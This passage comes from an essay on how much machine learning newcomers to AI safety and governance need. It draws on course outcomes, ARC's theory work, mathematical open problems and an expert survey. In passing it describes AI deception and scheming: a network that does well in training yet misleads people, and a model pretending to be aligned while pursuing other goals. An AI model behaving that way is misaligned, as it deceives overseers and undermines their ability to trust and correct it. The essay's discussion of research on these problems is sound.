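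Choosing a problem is harder to measure, and people are not especially good at it either. Anthropic built a separate benchmark, TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, and asked models to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic estimated that other human researchers would agree 77% of the time. Before the researchers discussed their ratings, they agreed with one another barely more often than chance. A newcomer who waits to start until they can tell good problems from bad ones could wait a long time.

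It is unclear how long any of this will hold. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Advice to learn a skill because AI lacks it may be out of date before a newcomer can finish a degree.

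### What happened to people who started with a course

AGISF let people begin reading about alignment with almost no ML, so its graduates' careers are relevant here. BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for the 2022 alignment course and made 342 offers. It estimated from application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. By early 2024, after searching public profiles and surveying alumni, it counted 123 of the 342 working on AI safety roughly full time, a little over a third.

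BlueDot credits the course with much less than the full increase of 105 people. Of those, 85 had already said they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them would be doing something else without the course. This split is reasonable, but it relies on BlueDot's own judgement of what people would have done. BlueDot did not report what happened to the 108 applicants who received no offer, who would have been an imperfect but useful comparison group.

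BlueDot didn't break the figures down by ML background or separate research engineers from people in governance or operations. Many of the 123 people could have learned ML after the course, or most could have known it already. The figures show that people can take a course with no ML requirement and later have a career in AI safety, but not whether beginners did as well as the rest. BlueDot had the applicants' CVs, so it could have made the comparison.

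In a later course, in June 2024, BlueDot asked participants to complete a project of about 20 hours. Half of them submitted one, and BlueDot rated 56% of the submissions as high quality. Participants often ran into implementation problems and wanted more help with research engineering, and some found 20 hours too short for anything substantial. These difficulties count against starting a technical project with no coding skill and no help, at least with the tools of 2024. But BlueDot also said that many hiring managers found people trying to enter the field lacking in critical thinking, clear writing and the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones.

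## Conceptual, mathematical and governance work

Nearly all theory and governance work in alignment requires a conceptual understanding of ML, because the systems involved are neural networks. These fields are still the obvious places to look for alignment work that needs little ML, since people who write proofs or draft legislation don't have to debug training runs. How much ML they need beyond a conceptual understanding depends on the job.

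### Theory at the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, looks for alignment strategies that would keep working however large models become and however they work inside. When it advertised for researchers in early 2022 it had only two, and it was open to people with no research background. 80,000 Hours reports four tests of fit that ARC gave, as of 2023:

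- creativity, such as having ideas for solving open problems in the field
- experience of designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts
- broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science
- having thought a lot about the alignment problem in particular

The work is about ML, even though ML is not on the list. ARC's showcase problem, Eliciting Latent Knowledge, is how to get an AI to report truthfully what it knows. Researchers propose a training method and then look for a counterexample, a way for a network to do well in training and still mislead people. This is hard without a clear idea of what training rewards. When a reader asked whether ARC was assuming that future AI would use ML, the reply was that the same difficulties would probably arise in other kinds of AI, but that it helped to think about something concrete that exists today.

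Theory has a high bar in other respects. 80,000 Hours suggests that would-be theorists ask whether they could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had planned their degree around it. Most people could not, whereas many could, given time, complete the 200 hours of ML that a newcomer might choose theory to avoid. 80,000 Hours also warns that theory has fewer jobs than empirical research, and that most of the junior ones are probably in universities.

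### An invitation to mathematicians

In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, invites working mathematicians with no experience of AI safety to try its open problems. He sorts the problems by mathematical field and puts the ML vocabulary in a short glossary.

Some of this mathematics involves no ML. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, the result in logic that if a formal system can prove that φ is true whenever φ is provable, it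 can prove φ.

Let φ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of φ existed, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make φ true. The system can verify this from the two programs, so it can prove □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove φ, so both FairBots cooperate.

Other problems in the same paper do involve training. In one well-known experiment, an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to move right, and kept doing so after the researchers moved the coin. Levine asks for a theory that predicts how likely a network is to ignore the coin in a one-dimensional version of the game. In this version, a two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate perfect play, and the coin is placed at random in a fraction ε of the training episodes. For linear policies, a theorem shows that the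 answer depends on how the inputs encode the positions and not on the network's random starting point. For two-layer networks of finite width, the question is open even when ε = 0. A mathematician could start on it knowing roughly as much machine learning as the AGISF primer taught.

Levine recommends ARENA to people who want engineering training and the Iliad Intensive to those who want theory. Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs the Intensive as a full-time course of about a month, with more mathematics and less coding than ARENA. According to its *Announcing* (2026), Iliad selects applicants on "estimated mathematical strength". In April 2026 it accepted 16 of 40 applicants, so the bar was not extreme. An organiser told someone with undergraduate calculus and probability, plus some self-taught linear algebra and real analysis, that this background would probably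 have been enough.

The April course had 20 one-day modules. Two were on deep learning, one was on ML engineering, and one was on reinforcement learning, where students could choose between a theoretical problem sheet and ARENA's introductory exercises. At about 6.5 hours a day, these four modules came to about 26 hours of ML, far more than a two-hour primer but a small fraction of the 150 to 200 hours in ML Safety Scholars. Iliad evidently thinks theorists should know some deep learning and is willing to teach it to them after they arrive. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course for 2026–27 that lists Iliad's curriculum as suggested reading, has no formal prerequisites.

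But mathematical skill may not stay scarce. In July 2026 Levine had Claude Fable write about 200 pages of open problems in one night, then used GPT-5.6 Sol to check that they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed began a public list. Sol also found a gap in a published proof of a version of Löb's theorem, which the mathematician responsible corrected. If AI can do this much of the work, more of a theorist's value will lie in deciding which theorems are worth proving. For questions like the one about the coin, that takes some understanding of how networks learn.

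### Broad study or early contact with problems

John Wentworth, who does theoretical research on agency, recommends much more study than most of his colleagues would. His *Study Guide* goes from programming in several languages, linear algebra and convex optimisation to information theory, economics, biology and control theory. For linear algebra alone, he used three textbooks and took two courses, then took two more on linear systems. He reasons that alignment would be better understood by now if its own tools were good enough, so a theorist needs many tools from other fields. He thinks a first exposure to each is usually enough, since it teaches people what to look up later, and that skipping a course's prerequisites is often a good idea.

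Wentworth includes hands-on ML because he treats existing AI systems as evidence about agency, as he does animals and markets. He considers courses that present networks as black boxes "basically useless" for theory. He would rather students build as much as possible from scratch, or take an old course where they work out gradients by hand. Buck Shlegeris likewise guessed that Redwood's bootcamp would help theorists.

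One critic, who had spent about a year learning the field, thought the guide demanded too much background before a student met the problem. Suppose a researcher wants to make an AI conservative, meaning roughly that it avoids strange ways of achieving its goals. The researcher has to decide whether that is the right property to aim for, and then either define it precisely or discard it. This is philosophical work, which textbooks on dynamical systems or economics don't teach. The critic would learn the obvious mathematics (linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms), study subproblems others had already isolated, and pick up the rest as needed.

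Wentworth suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them. That gives students some contact with real problems, but nobody tells them whether their attempts were any good. The critic was pessimistic about most independent conceptual work for a related reason. The critic thought people should first learn how to do research, for example by doing half a PhD or working with someone experienced.

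On this view, research experience is scarce, and neither a primer nor mathematics textbooks can supply it. Both recommendations rest on personal experience. Wentworth says his guide largely reflects his own path, and the critic offered a best guess. But reading about a few existing subproblems takes days, while Wentworth's courses take years, so a student loses little time by doing the reading first.

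### Whether theorists should practise engineering

Roman Leventov, who had spent ten years as a software engineer, wrote *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* in 2023 to the fellowship now called MATS. He argued that the ML courses future alignment researchers were taking mostly taught engineering, which he thought helped only people going into mechanistic interpretability. He wanted theorists to study cognitive science and the philosophy of science instead.

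Part of Leventov's reasoning was that ML methods get replaced. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had predicted that within five years nobody would use the kind of language model then dominant, and Leventov did not find this "that crazy". The five years are not up, but in late 2026 language models still lead the field, so theorists who learned how they work have not wasted their time.

One reader objected that software engineering lets people run experiments very quickly, "which makes it harder to be wrong", and that ML theory is useful for reasoning about minds. Leventov accepted that ML theory was not useless, but criticized courses that spend a long time on building basic networks. He also thought learning from one's own mistakes was inefficient, and that theorists would gain more from reading about how other people's systems had failed.

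The objection is convincing for claims that an experiment can test. A theorist who expects networks to prefer the simpler of two rules can train a small network to find out, whereas reading may only supply more arguments on each side. But much conceptual work is about systems far more capable than any that exist, which can't be tested this way. AI agents can also now write the code for a small experiment, so a theorist can get some of the benefit without taking an engineering course.

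### Ngo's case against borrowing ML's concepts

Richard Ngo, who designed AGISF, now thinks that the alignment field paid too much attention to ML's way of describing things. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026) compares the basic concepts, or ontologies, of the ML and alignment communities. In classical ML, designers gave an agent its goals through a reward function, so the idea of telling an AI what to do did not fit naturally. Neither did situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. Both concepts later proved to describe language models well, and ML researchers adopted them. Ngo suspects that most of these researchers would still give confused answers if asked why models follow instructions.

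Alignment researchers spent a lot of effort translating their ideas into ML terms, and Ngo thinks this sometimes confused them. One example is goal misgeneralisation, which his own course taught in week 2. He objects that "correct" generalisation is not well defined. In the coin game, "move right" and "get the coin" fit the training levels equally well. Saying that the agent misgeneralised suggests that the training data favoured "get the coin", when it was only what the designers intended.

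Ngo is also critical of weak-to-strong generalisation, a line of OpenAI research on whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker model's supervision. The weaker model stands in for people, who might one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time and found the research unpromising because it stayed within ML's concepts. He now thinks less of his own paper on alignment from a deep learning perspective for much the same reason.

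Ngo concedes that mainstream ML researchers are good at pushing alignment researchers to be more precise and to build on existing literature. He is also less sure about "out-of-context reasoning", Owain Evans's term for a model's use of facts it learned in training that are not in its prompt. Putting that idea in ML terms seems to have led to interesting experiments.

In the more contentious second half of the essay, Ngo argues that alignment concepts such as scheming (an AI pretending to be aligned while pursuing other goals) have become too vague to think clearly with. He says that most new ideas come from people outside the main safety organisations, including some who study the personas that language models adopt.

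Several people disagreed in the comments on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*. Leo Gao dismissed the persona work as "unfalsifiable just so stories" and thought typical safety work at AI companies did more good, because the alignment of current models will matter directly if AI soon begins to improve itself. Someone else guessed that thinking in personas had helped explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave more widely. Another commenter had not seen researchers treat scheming as all or nothing, and thought it unrealistic to delay empirical work until the field had a scientific understanding of honesty. This commenter also thought researchers shouldn't have to settle what "alignment" means before using a working concept of scheming. Much of the dispute is over whether researchers can clarify a vague concept by experimenting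 or have to clarify it first.

Ngo's essay is about which concepts the field should use, and he does not advise newcomers to skip ML. His objection to "misgeneralisation" would make little sense to someone who didn't know that many different networks can fit the same training data.

### What ML experts know about alignment

Knowing ML does not seem to bring much knowledge of alignment with it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, all of whom had taken graduate-level ML courses or worked in ML for at least a year. They rated their own familiarity with eight terms. These are the shares who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it:

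| Term | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (the tendency of different goals to lead to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation) | 63% |

Safety researchers knew the alignment terms better and the ML terms slightly less well. But they made up only 9.3% of the sample, about ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Familiarity with Markov random fields is also a poor test of whether someone can work with modern language models. The survey is therefore weak evidence that safety researchers know less ML, and it isn't evidence that they can do their work without it.

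The result for everyone else is stronger, though only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was small (−0.23), and the causation could go in either direction, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. A newcomer who spent a year on ML courses would probably still have most of the alignment reading to do.

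### Governance

Lawyers, diplomats and most policy analysts need to understand machine learning concepts well enough to tell whether a proposed rule fits how developers build AI. People who design model evaluations, estimate how much computing power a training run used or write technical standards need to know more. 80,000 Hours treats experimental work on safety standards, such as the work of the testing organisation METR, as empirical research, which involves a lot of programming.

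Misunderstanding ML could lead to bad policy. Suppose a law allows a company to release an AI system once it has passed 3,000 test cases that the developer kept out of training. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is 0.1%. But this bound holds only for cases of the same kind as the tests. In the coin game, the levels kept out of training would also have the coin at the right-hand end, so the agent would pass all of them and then fail as soon as somebody moved the coin.

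Levine points out that two networks can agree on every case like the training data and differ elsewhere, so a test made only of such cases cannot tell them apart. Legislators who picture AI as a program with fixed rules may respond by asking for 30,000 cases of the same kind, which would help no more than 3,000. They should ask for different kinds of cases, preferably ones the developer did not choose. Conceptual literacy is enough to see this, but choosing the cases and deciding how many failures to allow require technical depth.

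BlueDot Impact lists no technical requirement for its 25-hour governance course, which is for people starting out in policy as well as experienced policy and technical professionals. BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance* describes the subject as the policy, coordination and institutional decisions that shape advanced AI. Policy professionals who need "deep technical grounding" can take the technical course instead.

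The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a three-month fellowship that is similarly open. Opportunity Desk (2026), a listings site, reported that the 2026 round welcomed both policy and technical backgrounds, from undergraduates to people with decades of experience. Fellows have a solid understanding of their own subject, of the policy questions IAPS works on, or of both. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative asks for more in a programme of technical research on governance, saying that strong candidates from law, policy or political science typically also have "a clear technical background".

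Some researchers think governance needs more people with technical skills. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists governance questions that require technical analysis and tools. The list shows that there is technical work to do, but not how many more people are needed to do it. 80,000 Hours says that governance work often benefits from technical training and industry experience, which most people lack, and that technical researchers may be able to move into governance later.

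Policy fellows' daily work shows most clearly why they need policy skills. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* mentions drafting briefings, organising meetings and reviewing legislative drafts, as well as working on technical guidelines. For most of these tasks, an ML engineer who had never read a bill would have as much to learn as a lawyer who had never trained a network. Two hours of videos would bring the lawyer up to the level that BlueDot's technical course requires.
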